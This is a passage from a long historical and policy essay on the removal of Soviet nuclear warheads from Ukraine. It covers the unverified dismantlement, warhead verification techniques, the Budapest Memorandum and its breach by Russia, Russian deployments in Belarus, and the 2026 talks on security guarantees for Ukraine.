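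General Zelentsov of the 12th Main Directorate opened the workshop in Kyiv by rejecting inspections: "No inspections of nuclear weapons by strangers are allowed." Bush and Gorbachev had not agreed on inspections, he said, so the ministry had no political basis for allowing them. He added that the warheads did not need labels because the army could already track each one by its serial number.

There is no particular reason to doubt Zelentsov about the serial numbers, since a military that constantly moved warheads between factories, depots and bases would have needed a register of them. But a serial number helps an outsider only if he can see the register and read the number on the weapon, and Zelentsov was offering neither. The outsider would also have needed a copy of the register from before the withdrawal, because the owner of a missing warhead could remove its entry.

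The Americans had brought a dozen kits to show how outsiders might label warheads. To tag a warhead, an inspector presses special tape against a small patch of its surface or its container and attaches a bar code to the impression. Under an electron microscope, the impression shows a pattern of tiny irregularities that nobody can copy. Cochran demonstrated the method on the back of his wristwatch. To seal a container, the inspector threads a fibre-optic cable through it and closes the cable with a padlock that crimps the fibres at random. Light shining through the cable makes a unique pattern, which changes if anyone tampers with the seal.

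Once inspectors had tagged every warhead, an untagged one would be evidence of a hidden stock. Paine and Cochran estimated that teams could tag all the weapons in Ukraine within weeks, and all American and Soviet ones within a few months. Zelentsov objected that seals were dangerous because nobody could reach a sealed warhead to make it safe. The Americans answered that a seal only reveals access rather than preventing it, and that crews could disable the warheads before sealing them.

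Schukin, a Russian participant who designed weapons at the Chelyabinsk-70 laboratory, proposed a joint study of a fuller procedure. The plan was sensible, but nobody carried it out. Technicians would have put each warhead in its own tagged and sealed container. At the dismantlement plant, they would have confirmed from its weight and radiation pattern that it was a warhead. They would then have taken it apart, burned the explosive, crushed the other components and stored the nuclear material under inspection.

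### The Ukrainian observers

Viktor Batjuk of the Ukrainian foreign ministry proposed a compromise in the dispute over reciprocity. He told the workshop that if the United States would not accept inspectors, Ukraine would be satisfied if its own military helped remove and destroy the warheads. He called this "inspection between allies". Zelentsov said he agreed completely but gave no details.

At Minsk ten days later, the CIS leaders agreed that Ukraine and Belarus would participate in destroying the weapons from their territory, again without saying how. The April 1992 protocol was supposed to specify how Ukraine would participate in destroying its tactical weapons. *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* (1994) provided for Ukraine's strategic warheads to be sent to Russia for dismantlement and gave Ukraine the right to monitor the process.

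Skipalskiy gives the main Ukrainian account of how Russia honoured these rights, and he speaks only of the tactical weapons. He told RFE/RL that the observers never got inside the processing plant, but he does not say whether he was there himself. Still, his account fits Zelentsov's insistence on keeping strangers away from warheads.

Even an observer with full access would have had trouble tracing a warhead from Ukraine to its dismantlement. Dismantlement plants were behind schedule, so the warhead might wait for years in a depot among thousands of others. If the Russians had let a Ukrainian officer watch technicians take a warhead apart, he would have needed a tag or serial number recorded before it left Ukraine to confirm that it came from there.

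Some in Kyiv hoped the United States would pay for a dismantlement plant in Ukraine, which would have let Ukraine see everything. Dubinin considered the idea too unrealistic to discuss. He wrote that no serious specialist would risk taking apart another country's warheads. His objection was reasonable, because a warhead contains high explosive and only its designers know exactly how it fits together.

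Batjuk said that Ukraine would ultimately rely on international inspection of the plutonium and uranium taken from the warheads. That inspection never happened in the form he imagined. Ukraine received reactor fuel, but Russia made the first deliveries from uranium it already had, so the fuel proved that Russia was compensating Ukraine for the warheads but not that it had dismantled them.

### How little the numbers settled

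The published dismantlement rates differed by a factor of four. Batenin said in December 1991 that two plants were taking apart about 1,500 warheads a year. The Russian atomic energy ministry later claimed that four plants could dismantle 5,500 to 6,000 a year. The CIA was confident that these plants could handle more than 1,500 and thought 4,000 credible. De Andreis and Calogero put the actual rate at 2,000 to 3,000 a year, which most accounts from the mid-1990s support.

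Russia would have had to destroy an estimated 27,000 to 28,000 warheads to reach the arsenal START II implied. At the reported rate, this would have taken nine to fourteen years. Russia could have finished sooner by using its full capacity, but nobody outside Russia could tell whether it was trying to.

Estimates of the whole stockpile were no more helpful. One widely used estimate was 32,000 warheads in mid-1993. In September 1994 the American defence department said Russia had about 25,000. If both were right, Russia had got rid of 7,000 warheads in about 15 months, two to three times as many as its plants would have dismantled at the reported rate. More likely, at least one estimate was wrong by thousands.

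In September 1994 John Deutch, the deputy defence secretary, estimated that Russia had between 6,000 and 13,000 tactical weapons. The gap between those figures is larger than the highest estimate of what left Ukraine. Three years earlier, the CIA's upper estimate had been 15,000, so a remaining stock of 13,000 would mean Russia had hardly begun to dismantle its tactical weapons, while 6,000 would mean the plants had worked on little else. De Andreis and Calogero could not say whether so many weapons remained because dismantlement was slow or because Russia had decided to keep them.

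More recent estimates are lower and narrower. The Federation of American Scientists put Russia's tactical stock at just under 1,500 warheads in 2025, and the State Department has given a range of 1,000 to 2,000. Russia publishes no figure, so analysts infer the number largely from the ships, aircraft and launchers that could use such weapons. These estimates leave out retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Compared with Deutch's range, they suggest that roughly 4,500 to 11,500 tactical warheads have left service since 1994, a reduction that outsiders did not observe.

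### The transparency talks of 1994 and 1995

The Clinton administration was more willing than its predecessor to accept inspections of American facilities. In March 1994 the two governments agreed to visit each other's stores of plutonium from dismantled weapons, at Pantex in Texas and Tomsk-7 in Siberia. That September, Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to regularly exchange detailed information on their total stocks of warheads and nuclear material. The exchanges would have given each side the baseline it lacked in 1991.

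The data exchange never took place. Both countries classified the information, so they first needed a legal agreement to protect each other's secrets. American negotiators presented a draft for the exchange in 1995, but Russia broke off the talks late that year.

Russian suspicion probably mattered more than the legal difficulty. The data exchange came close to the full inventory that Primakov had warned Yeltsin about in 1992, and Primakov became foreign minister in January 1996. The talks could have stopped without his personal intervention, because his view was common in the security services, relations with Washington were getting worse, and Russia had already received the warheads without having to reveal anything about them.

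### How to confirm a warhead without seeing inside

Even when two governments want inspections, inspectors need a way to confirm that a container holds a real warhead. Otherwise a state could hand over a dummy, receive credit for destroying it and keep the real weapon. But the obvious checks, such as an X-ray or a detailed measurement of the radiation, would show how the weapon works. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), leaked details such as yield-to-mass ratios or methods of miniaturisation could help other states or groups build better weapons.

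One answer is an information barrier, a computer between the detector and the inspector. The detector measures the object in full, but the computer shows the inspector only a simple result, such as a green or red light. The inspector then has to trust the computer. If the state that owns the warhead built the computer, it might show green for a dummy. If the inspectors built it, the owner will worry that it secretly stores the measurements. Each side wants to take the computer apart after the other has handled it.

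Another approach is to compare the object with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as real. The comparison is worthless if the template is fake, as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) acknowledges. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests taking the template from a deployed missile that inspectors choose on a surprise visit. A state that relies on its missiles for deterrence is unlikely to put fake warheads on them.

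Physicists have since worked out how to compare a warhead with a template without recording either one's design. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes an experiment based on a proposal by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston. The owner loads a set of detectors with a hidden "negative" of the template, so that counts start low where many neutrons will pass through and high where few will. The inspectors then send neutrons through the object. If it matches the template, the new counts fill in the negative, every detector ends at about the same total, and the inspectors see a featureless result. If the object is different, part of its outline appears.

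The inspectors choose at random which set of detectors goes with which object, to stop the owner from preparing one negative for the real template and another for a dummy. The detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they need no electronics that could hide a false result or store a secret one. The experimenters tested the method on ordinary objects rather than warheads.

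None of this was available in 1992, but it may not have been necessary for the strategic weapons. Their warheads came straight off missiles that had been on duty, which *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* proposes as a source for a trustworthy template. If observers had sealed each warhead in a container as it came off the missile and checked the seal at the plant, they could have been fairly confident about what was inside without measuring it. The tactical weapons would have been harder to verify, because most were already in bunkers and observers would have had to take the owner's word for what each container held.

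### The Trilateral Initiative and Mayak

In September 1996, Russia, the United States and the IAEA started the Trilateral Initiative to see whether the agency could inspect nuclear material from dismantled weapons. Under the NPT, nuclear powers do not have to accept such inspections. They can volunteer a list of facilities for the agency to visit, and can usually withdraw material from inspection later. The initiative was meant to produce a firmer commitment that material placed under inspection would never return to weapons.

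Much of the material was still in the secret shape used in a warhead, so the specialists built an information barrier that revealed only whether a closed container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed minimum. The equipment worked in demonstrations, and by 2002 the three sides had also drafted a model legal agreement.

Neither government signed one. By then Presidents George W. Bush and Putin preferred looser arrangements, and their Moscow Treaty of May 2002 on strategic warheads had no inspection rules of its own. The initiative had found workable solutions to much of the technical problem, but it could not give Russia or the United States a reason to use them. It would also have started rather late in the process, so the agency would have known that a container held weapon plutonium, but not how many warheads Russia had taken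 apart or how many it had left.

The store at Mayak, in the Urals, was the obvious place to try the method. Russian officials had wanted such a store from the beginning. In December 1991 Mikhailov told Americans visiting Moscow that all of the first $400 million in aid should go to it, and Zelentsov then told the Kyiv workshop that storage space for plutonium was "the main bottleneck". The United States paid for much of the building, which opened in 2003, and Russia began moving plutonium into it in 2006.

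American officials wanted to confirm that the plutonium had come from weapons, since that was what Congress had paid for. Russia did not want the measurements to reveal anything about the warheads, and the two sides never completed an agreement on how to check this. The United States had more leverage before the storage building was finished, when it could still have withheld money. But withholding money would have delayed construction and left the plutonium in worse storage for longer.

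### Why the uranium sale was easier to monitor

Monitoring worked best where the United States was buying something. Under the HEU purchase agreement, American monitors regularly visited the Russian plants that processed the uranium and watched workers convert weapons uranium into a form suitable for dilution. Instruments on the pipes measured the enrichment and flow as the HEU mixed with the blendstock. Russian monitors visited American plants to check that the uranium went into reactor fuel.

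The sale therefore had the reciprocity missing in 1991. Both sides also had a commercial reason to measure accurately, because the price depended on quantity and enrichment. Secrecy was less of a problem too, because uranium no longer has the shape of a weapon component once it is cut up, oxidised or turned into gas.

Russia's sale of 500 tonnes of HEU is still the best evidence that it dismantled many warheads. American reactors used the uranium as fuel, so it can't be in weapons today. But monitors did not see the warheads, and Russia had disclosed in 1993 that it owned up to 1,200 tonnes of HEU, some of it outside weapons, so some of the uranium it sold may not have come from warheads. The common figure of 20,000 dismantled warheads was calculated from the tonnage and is not a count of what the plants took apart. The sale also did not include the plutonium from the warheads. Russia has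 reportedly kept warhead components intact, although it had equipment that could crush them.

### Whether speed justified the lack of checks

The case for moving the weapons first and checking later was strong at the end of 1991. There were tactical weapons in ten republics that autumn, some of the older warheads had no working locks, and Cheney said he worried that 250 weapons could be lost. START I had taken nine years to negotiate, and a treaty on warheads would have needed new equipment, new laws and a Russian government stable enough to sign it. According to the National Security Archive, none of the weapons leaked. Nobody can prove this without an inventory, but no stolen Soviet warhead has turned up in more than thirty years, which is fairly good evidence.

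Paine and Cochran would answer that tagging required only weeks. Their estimate was optimistic, since they had shown the method on a wristwatch and not in a working depot, but it suggests that time was not the real obstacle. Russia refused inspections because the United States would not accept the same ones, and neither position depended on how soon the trains had to leave. The lack of checks even put the schedule at risk, because Kravchuk suspended the transfer in March 1992, saying he could not tell what Russia was doing with the warheads.

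The argument from speed also applies only to the move itself. By 6 May 1992 the tactical weapons were in Russia and the emergency was largely over. Dismantling them would take years, so the two governments had plenty of time to add inspections at the depots and plants. But the United States lacked leverage over Russia, which had the weapons, and at least until 1994 Washington was mostly unwilling to open American sites in return.

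Brookings judges that the Trilateral Statement's implementation went "fairly smoothly", and this is true of the trains, the fuel and the silos, which the parties could count. American officials mostly knew that consolidation was not disarmament, although critics say the West treated it as such. Those officials had wanted a single nuclear successor state above all. Ukraine had more reason to feel misled, because it had asked for the weapons to be destroyed and had been promised this in the agreements it signed. Skipalskiy recalls that the Russians and their Ukrainian supporters boasted of having taken "the meat" and left Ukraine "the bones" when the last tactical weapon had gone.

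Russia has probably dismantled or rebuilt the warheads from Ukraine by now, since Kataev gave their permitted life as 12 years. But plutonium lasts for thousands of years, and no agreement stopped Russia from using the plutonium from those warheads in new ones.

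## The Budapest Memorandum and its breach

Ukraine had little ability to check what Russia did with the warheads it received, and even less to enforce the promises made in return. Leonid Kuchma, Boris Yeltsin, Bill Clinton and British prime minister John Major signed those promises in Budapest on 5 December 1994, the day Ukraine joined the NPT. Belarus and Kazakhstan received almost identical memoranda at the same meeting. France and China gave Ukraine similar assurances separately, according to Euromaidan Press (2014), a Ukrainian news site.

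### What the six paragraphs promised

The *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994) has six paragraphs. Russia, Britain and the United States make promises to Ukraine in the first five, and all four states promise to consult in the sixth. The table shows where the same governments had made similar promises before. The Helsinki Final Act is a 1975 declaration in which most European states, the United States and Canada accepted one another's borders.

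| Paragraph | Promise | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 |
| 2 | Not to threaten or use force against Ukraine, except in self-defence or otherwise in line with the UN Charter | UN Charter, 1945 |
| 3 | Not to use economic coercion to subordinate Ukraine's sovereign rights to their own interests | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 |
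| 4 | To seek immediate UN Security Council action if Ukraine suffers or faces aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used" | Declarations to non-nuclear members of the NPT, 1968 |
| 5 | Not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it joins a nuclear state in attacking them or their allies | American and British declarations, 1978 |
| 6 | To consult if a question arises about these commitments | None |

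In each of the first five paragraphs the three governments "reaffirm" a commitment or an obligation. Grant, an international lawyer at Cambridge, infers in *The Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994* (2014) that they thought they were already bound. The only clearly new promise was to consult. Grant also counts the Security Council promise as new, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had told all non-nuclear members of the NPT much the same thing in 1968. Ukraine did gain a document about itself, in which Yeltsin signed a promise to respect its existing borders. This was worth having while Russian politicians were disputing its right to Crimea.

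Paragraph 3 came close to a promise Ukraine had sought from Russia in January 1993 not to apply economic pressure or cut off energy. But the paragraph doesn't define coercion, and a supplier can nearly always say it only wants a fair price. Grant thinks it would be surprising if three economically powerful states had accepted a legal ban on securing "advantages of any kind" over Ukraine.

Paragraph 4 probably obliges the three governments to go to the Security Council only if an attack or threat against Ukraine involves nuclear weapons. The words "in which nuclear weapons are used" could apply only to threats, in which case any attack would trigger the obligation. Grant considers this reading possible but doubtful, because the whole document is about nuclear disarmament. The 1968 declarations also count against it, since they dealt only with nuclear aggression.

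### Assurance or guarantee

In American usage at the time, a security guarantee obliged one state to defend another, as an alliance treaty does. An assurance was only a promise to respect or support the other state's security. Ukraine had asked for guarantees, but neither the Bush nor the Clinton administration was willing to promise to fight for it or expected the Senate to ratify such a treaty.

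Russian and Ukrainian normally use one word for both "assurance" and "guarantee", and the titles of the Russian and Ukrainian texts use the word for "guarantees". According to Pifer, American lawyers anticipated the problem, and the American side read a statement into the negotiating record that the weaker English meaning applied in all three languages.

All three language versions are equally valid, and some Ukrainians have based an argument on this. *The Budapest Memorandum reality check*, an opinion article by Czolij, cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under the convention, conflicting language versions are given the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the agreement's purpose. He argues that Ukraine gave up a powerful arsenal because it relied on real commitments. This is a fair argument that the promises were serious, but not that they created an alliance, because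 none of the six paragraphs contains a promise to defend Ukraine, whichever word is used in the title.

The British government also emphasised the nuclear promises. Three days after the ceremony, a member of the House of Lords asked what Britain had promised. Baroness Chalker, answering for the government, began with the commitment to go to the Security Council over the use or threatened use of nuclear weapons, according to Hansard (1994), the official record of Parliament.

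Budjeryn's archival work shows that Ukraine's leaders knew the assurances were weak. Averre (2026) writes in *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can’t Make Same Mistake with Putin* that Kuchma believed he was securing a peaceful future, but Kuchma may only have hoped so.

### Whether the memorandum was legally binding

Governments can sign a document without creating any legal duty. When states dispute whether a document is binding, the International Court of Justice looks first at its words and then at the circumstances of the signing. In July 1994 it ruled against Bahrain, whose foreign minister had signed minutes of a meeting and later said he had meant only a political understanding. The court held that a minister who signs a text recording commitments cannot redefine it afterwards.

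Some features of the memorandum suggest that it was binding. It took effect on signature, like many treaties, and specified which language versions were authentic. The four governments also issued a joint declaration in purely political language on the same day, and Grant asks why they would have needed a second political statement in legal form. He also asks whether a state would give up a nuclear arsenal for a promise with no legal force. Ukraine may have been willing to, because it was also getting fuel, aid and debt relief.

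However, no parliament ratified the memorandum. Grant points out that Ukraine was a country of more than 40 million people between NATO and Russia, so a binding defence commitment would have changed the security of the whole continent. It would be strange for governments to make such a commitment in six paragraphs without saying how they would carry it out.

The signatories' later conduct does not settle whether the assurances were legally binding. In 2009 Russia and the United States declared that the assurances would outlast START I, which was about to expire, but did not say whether they were legal or political. In July 2010 Ukraine's parliament raised the idea of a new treaty to develop the memorandum, which suggests that it considered the existing text insufficient. Belarus complained in 2013 that American sanctions violated the economic promise in its own memorandum, and the American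 embassy in Minsk replied that the document was "not legally binding". Ukraine registered its memorandum with the United Nations only in October 2014, after Russia had taken Crimea.

Whether the memorandum was legally binding matters less in practice than the prominence of the dispute suggests. The UN Charter already barred Russia from using force against Ukraine. In 1997 the two countries also signed a friendship treaty that recognised their border, and both parliaments ratified it. If Russia would break both, a binding version of the same promise would probably not have stopped it. Legal force would have mattered most for paragraph 6, which commits the parties to consult, but a state could have met that commitment by attending a meeting.

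### Why nobody could enforce it

The memorandum provided for no court, arbitrator or penalties. According to the Diplomatic Academy's *Could a Breached 1994 Accord Provide Diplomatic Cover for Ukraine Talks?* (2022), nobody planned for a signatory invading Ukraine.

The Security Council could not fill this gap. Its five permanent members, each of which can veto a resolution, are the same five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers. Paragraph 4 could therefore really help only against a nuclear-armed state outside the five, such as India or Pakistan, and neither of those threatened Ukraine. Ukrainian politicians feared Russia, which could veto any help from the Council.

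That left consultation under paragraph 6, which gave no deadline for a meeting, did not say who would call it, and attached no consequence to staying away. Grant compares this provision with the 1960 treaty on Cyprus, in which Britain, Greece and Turkey promised to consult if anyone violated the island's settlement. That promise did little good in any phase of the long crisis there.

The promises to respect Ukraine's borders and not use force against it had no end date, but after the last warheads left by train in 1996, Ukraine had none to withhold if Russia broke its promises.

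### Gas, trade and the bombers of 1999

The economic promise came under strain first. Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, cut supplies to Ukraine in January 2006 in a dispute over prices, and again in January 2009 for almost three weeks. Ukraine's president at the time wanted the country to join NATO and the European Union, and many Ukrainians saw the cuts as punishment. But Ukraine was paying less than Gazprom's Western customers and was often behind with its payments, so the motive is hard to prove.

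The trade dispute of August 2013 is closer to the coercion that paragraph 3 forbids. Russian customs officers held up Ukrainian goods at the border while Ukraine was preparing to sign an association agreement with the European Union. One of Putin's advisers said publicly that Russia would tighten customs checks if Ukraine signed. Because his statement tied the pressure to a sovereign decision, Russia could not easily present the checks as part of an ordinary commercial dispute.

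Gas debt also led Ukraine to hand over heavy bombers and cruise missiles it still had after the last warheads were gone. In 1999 it agreed to give Russia eight Tu-160 and three Tu-95 bombers and about 575 Kh-55 cruise missiles, and Russia cancelled roughly $285 million of gas debt in return. If Ukraine had inherited about 600 of these missiles, as Budjeryn estimates, it gave up nearly all of them.

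At the time, the exchange looked sensible. Ukraine had no use for long-range nuclear bombers, could not afford to maintain them, and owed the money. Russia got bombers it was no longer building.

In November 2022 the British defence ministry reported that the wreckage of a Kh-55 had turned up in Ukraine. It thought Russia had probably replaced the nuclear warhead with ballast and fired the missile as a decoy to use up Ukrainian air defences. Ukrainian military officials said Russia was firing the missiles Ukraine had handed over. This is plausible, but Russia also had its own Kh-55s, so investigators would have to match a serial number on the debris with the transfer papers to prove it. The bombers are a clearer loss, since Russia has used both types to launch cruise missiles at Ukraine.

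### Crimea in 2014

Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, fled Kyiv in February 2014 after mass protests. Days later, at the end of the month, Russian troops began seizing airports and other key sites in Crimea. Ukraine's parliament appealed to the memorandum's signatories, and Ukraine requested consultations under paragraph 6. Russia dismissed the request. The British, American and Ukrainian foreign ministers met in Paris on 5 March without Russia, according to the Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Joint statement by Foreign Ministers of UK, US and Ukraine* (2014).

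Ten days later Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution declaring the planned referendum in Crimea invalid. By 21 March it had annexed the peninsula. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and later sent aid, but they ruled out fighting, which the memorandum did not require.

Russian officials gave several inconsistent justifications. On 4 March Putin said that if Ukraine had had a revolution, a new state had arisen, and Russia had signed no binding documents with that state. On 19 March the Russian foreign ministry accepted that the memorandum contained obligations, and said that Russia, the United States and Britain had to be "guarantors" of Ukraine's sovereign rights. But it accused the United States of instigating a coup and denied that Russia had ever promised to keep part of Ukraine's population in the country against its will. In 2016 the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov,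 said that the memorandum contained only one obligation, not to attack Ukraine with nuclear weapons.

Lavrov's statement is wrong because the nuclear promise is only one of six in the memorandum. Putin's argument is weaker still, because a state normally keeps its obligations when its government changes, even through a revolution. Russia itself relied on a much broader idea of continuity in 1991, when it took over the Soviet Union's Security Council seat and its place in the NPT after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist.

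Paragraph 1 protects Ukraine's "existing borders" and makes no exception for referendums, so it does not support the ministry's argument about self-determination. That argument is the only one based on conditions in Crimea, where many inhabitants did feel close to Russia, but the referendum there was held three weeks after foreign troops had arrived.

### Failed consultations and the invasion of 2022

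Ukraine again asked the signatories for a meeting in November 2018, after Russia fired on three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait and captured them. Valeriy Chaly, a former deputy foreign minister and ambassador to Washington, says in РБК-Украина's Russian-language interview *Если вам предлагают что-то "похожее" на пятую статью НАТО* that Ukraine wrote to the signatories under presidents Viktor Yushchenko and Petro Poroshenko. He says they first answered that their assurances covered only a nuclear threat, and the second time did not want to discuss the matter because one of the guarantors had become the aggressor.

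According to Chaly, China's promise proved just as weak. When asked what it meant, the Chinese diplomat Wang Yi said that China would not attack Ukraine with nuclear weapons.

On 19 February 2022, with Russian troops massed at the border, President Volodymyr Zelensky told the Munich Security Conference that Ukraine had tried three times since 2014 to convene consultations and would try again. If they failed, he said, Ukraine would have every right to believe that the memorandum was not working and to doubt everything it had agreed in 1994. Putin cited these remarks when he claimed that Ukraine might build nuclear weapons. Russia invaded on 24 February, and the next day it vetoed a Security Council resolution deploring the attack.

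Russia has clearly broken its promises on borders and force, but it is harder to argue that the United States and Britain broke any of theirs. They respected Ukraine's borders and agreed to meet in 2014. Since 2022 they have given Ukraine weapons, which the memorandum did not require. The Ukrainian complaint against them is really that they promised too little in 1994 for what they asked Ukraine to do.

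### Russian nuclear weapons return to Belarus

Belarus had been free of nuclear weapons since November 1996. In February 2022, three days after the invasion of Ukraine began, a referendum removed from Belarus's constitution the commitment to being a nuclear-free zone. On 25 March 2023 Putin announced that Russia would finish building a storage facility for tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus by 1 July. On 16 June he said that the first warheads had arrived and that the rest would follow by the end of the year.

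The Federation of American Scientists' *Depot In Belarus Shows New Upgrades Possibly For Russian Nuclear Warhead Storage* (2024) compared these claims with satellite pictures. The evidence for delivery systems is good. Russia supplied Belarus with Iskander short-range missile launchers in 2022, and pictures appear to show them near the town of Asipovichy. The Belarusian defence ministry also released a video of a pilot describing his new nuclear role. Analysts traced the video to Lida, about 40 kilometres from Lithuania. The Soviet and then Russian army based SS-25 missiles near Lida until the 1990s.

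The evidence for warheads is weaker. According to a leaked CIA report, a senior Russian officer inspected a possible storage site near Asipovichy in February 2023, and construction at a depot there started at about that time. By June the depot had a new double fence, but Russian nuclear stores normally have three or four. The federation's analysts were "underwhelmed". They could see no bunker inside the fence or separate housing for the Russian guards from the 12th Main Directorate, and conventional explosives were stored next door. A group that monitors Belarusian railways had reported that the warheads would arrive at Prudok station, more than 200 kilometres to the north, but pictures of the station showed no preparations either.

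By January 2024 the depot had four fences and a guarded entrance, much closer to the Russian standard. That March, Western officials told Foreign Policy magazine that the deployment had taken place, though it was unclear whether they meant the warheads or only the launchers. The new fences are reasonable evidence that Russia wanted to be able to store warheads at Asipovichy, but they don't show that any were there. Outsiders could not confirm that tactical weapons had returned to Belarus, just as they could not confirm in 1992 that the last ones had left.

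Russia has since added a longer-range missile, the Oreshnik. Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, writes that it has a range of about 3,500 kilometres and can carry up to six nuclear warheads. Russia first fired one in November 2024, with inert projectiles, at the Yuzhmash factory in Dnipro, where American contractors had helped Ukraine dismantle its SS-19s thirty years earlier.

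Putin said in August 2025 that he and Lukashenka had chosen sites for the missile in Belarus, and on 18 December Lukashenka announced that it had arrived. A week later Lewis and two colleagues used satellite images to identify the probable base, a former airfield at Krichev, five kilometres from the Russian border. A Reuters journalist obtained confirmation of the location. Given the missile's range, moving it five kilometres into Belarus gives Russia no military advantage, so the purpose is more likely political, as with the tactical weapons.

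In September 2026 the head of Ukrainian military intelligence, Oleh Ivashchenko, claimed that Russia's 101st Missile Brigade, which has the Oreshnik, was in Belarus (Kyiv Independent, *Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus*). But he saw no sign that Belarus was preparing to join the war and rated the threat from there as low. In November the Belarusian foreign minister, Maxim Ryzhenkov, called the stationing of tactical nuclear weapons and the Oreshnik in Belarus a forced response to militarisation in the European Union (Миронов 2026, *В МИД Белоруссии объяснили размещение "Орешника" в республике*, a report for Russian state television).

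Both governments say the weapons are in Belarus. Centrum.cz's *Zelenskyj varuje*, an article on a Czech news portal, points out that nobody has publicly confirmed how many launchers Belarus has or whether complete missiles have arrived. It is also unclear how much say Belarus has over the weapons. Putin has said that Russia will keep operational control but that Belarus may choose targets, which would give Belarus little influence if Russia decides whether to fire.

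The deployment only partly reverses the consolidation of the 1990s. Russia has moved weapons out of its territory but has not given them to anyone, so the number of nuclear states has not grown. Kazakhstan proposed much the same arrangement in 1992, but the United States wanted every weapon removed. The promises in Belarus's own memorandum do not rule out the deployment, because Russia, Britain and the United States made them to Belarus, not to its neighbours.

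### The search for better guarantees

The memorandum's failure has shaped what Ukraine asks for in talks to end the war. In Berlin in December 2025, the American envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner offered Zelensky guarantees resembling Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which allies treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Officials said the offer would go to the US Senate and would not stay open forever, according to the Khaleej Times' *Ukraine cannot risk another Budapest Memorandum as Trump delays guarantees* (2026), an opinion article.

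Senate approval would address one weakness of the 1994 memorandum. On 22 October 2026 Zelensky said that Ukraine was negotiating detailed guarantees that Congress would approve, not another Budapest Memorandum, according to 24hod.sk's *Nie ďalšie Budapeštianske memorandum. Kyjev žiada bezpečnostné záruky od USA* (2026). He also wanted NATO membership, support from a European "coalition of the willing" with American backing, and a strong, well-funded Ukrainian army.

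UA.News' *Negotiations in Abu Dhabi* reports that Ukraine wants its partners to agree in advance what military and other help they would send if Russia attacked again, so that the response would be automatic. It also wants them to keep supplying weapons and intelligence, possibly station European troops in the country, and provide at least ten years of funding for an army of 800,000. These requests address the gaps in the memorandum fairly directly. An automatic response would replace consultation, and neither the army nor the partners' help would depend on a Security Council vote.

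Diplomacy sped up in November 2026. Officials from Ukraine, the United States, France, Britain, Germany and NATO discussed security guarantees for Ukraine in Brussels on the 5th, according to Ракурс's *Украина, США и ЕС в Брюсселе провели переговоры по гарантиям безопасности*. Witkoff said Ukrainian and European delegations discussed them again in Abu Dhabi on the 10th, as reported in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Witkoff confirms Ukraine security guarantees featured in Abu Dhabi talks* (2026). But when the Russians joined the talks, they asked for guarantees of their own, including limits on NATO troops in eastern Europe.

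Later that month Kushner told European leaders in Berlin that Russia was "comfortable" with NATO-style guarantees for Ukraine. A day later President Trump, who had just met Putin in Shenzhen, said he didn't want to talk about guarantees because "we got to get a deal first". Kushner's claim is also hard to reconcile with Russia's demands. According to the Khaleej Times article, Russia still wanted the rest of the Donbas, a permanent ban on Ukraine joining NATO, a cap on the size of Ukraine's army and the withdrawal of NATO forces from the alliance's eastern members. Capping the army would weaken the part of Ukraine's plan that depends least on other countries' promises.

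Chaly is sceptical of any guarantee described as "like" Article 5 unless it sets out clear duties and a way to carry them out. He has a point, because Article 5 is itself loosely worded. It lets each ally take "such action as it deems necessary", and it deters attacks largely because allied troops, bases and joint plans back it. The same wording without the troops would offer Ukraine much less protection, even if the Senate approved it.

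On the memorandum's anniversary in December 2026, Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Zelensky's office, drew a similar conclusion. He wrote that Ukraine had given up its arsenal for "naive fables" about respect for its sovereignty and borders, and that security agreements need enough force behind them to deter an aggressor, according to TSN's *Украина усвоила очень дорогой урок* (2026). He posted a photograph of Ukrainian Tu-22 bombers being scrapped in the early 2000s.

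The order of the bargain is also in dispute. In 1994 Ukraine at least had the signed assurances before it sent away the last of its warheads. Under Trump's November 2026 statement, Ukraine would settle the terms of peace, including territory, before it knows what will protect the rest of the country. The Financial Times reported that his administration wanted an agreement by early January, before the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. If the guarantees come later, a different Congress will vote on them, and Ukraine may already have given up land it cannot get back.

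## Whether Ukraine could have kept the weapons, and whether they would have protected it

Ukrainians who regret the 1994 bargain often argue that Russia would never have attacked a nuclear-armed country. "If you have nuclear weapons, people don't invade you," Pavlo Rizanenko, a member of the Rada, said after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. His argument assumes that Ukraine could have taken command of the Soviet weapons on its soil, and that they would then have kept the Russian army out. Each assumption needs its own evidence, because Russia might have invaded even if Ukraine controlled the weapons, or might have held back even if Ukraine only appeared to control them.

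### Why Ukraine could not simply fire them

A blocking device stops a crew from arming or launching a weapon until someone enters the right code. Without the code, officers cannot fire, even if they have the missile, the launch equipment and an order from their own president. Moscow held the codes throughout. The CIS leaders had agreed that Yeltsin would consult them before any launch, but he may not always have had to. *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017) reports that in January 1992 Nazarbaev told the French foreign minister of a secret decree that let Yeltsin order a strike in an emergency without consulting anyone.

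Ukraine could not install its own device to block a launch either. On 9 April 1992 the Rada called for "technical means" to prevent launches from Ukrainian territory. A week earlier, Kravchuk's Defence Council had put the idea to Yakiv Aizenberg, the director of Khartron, a Kharkiv firm that designed missile guidance and targeting systems. He confirmed that a "blocking button" could not be added to the command system without Russian consent. Taking the missiles out of Moscow's system and launching them independently would have been harder still than adding a veto to it, which was all Ukraine wanted.

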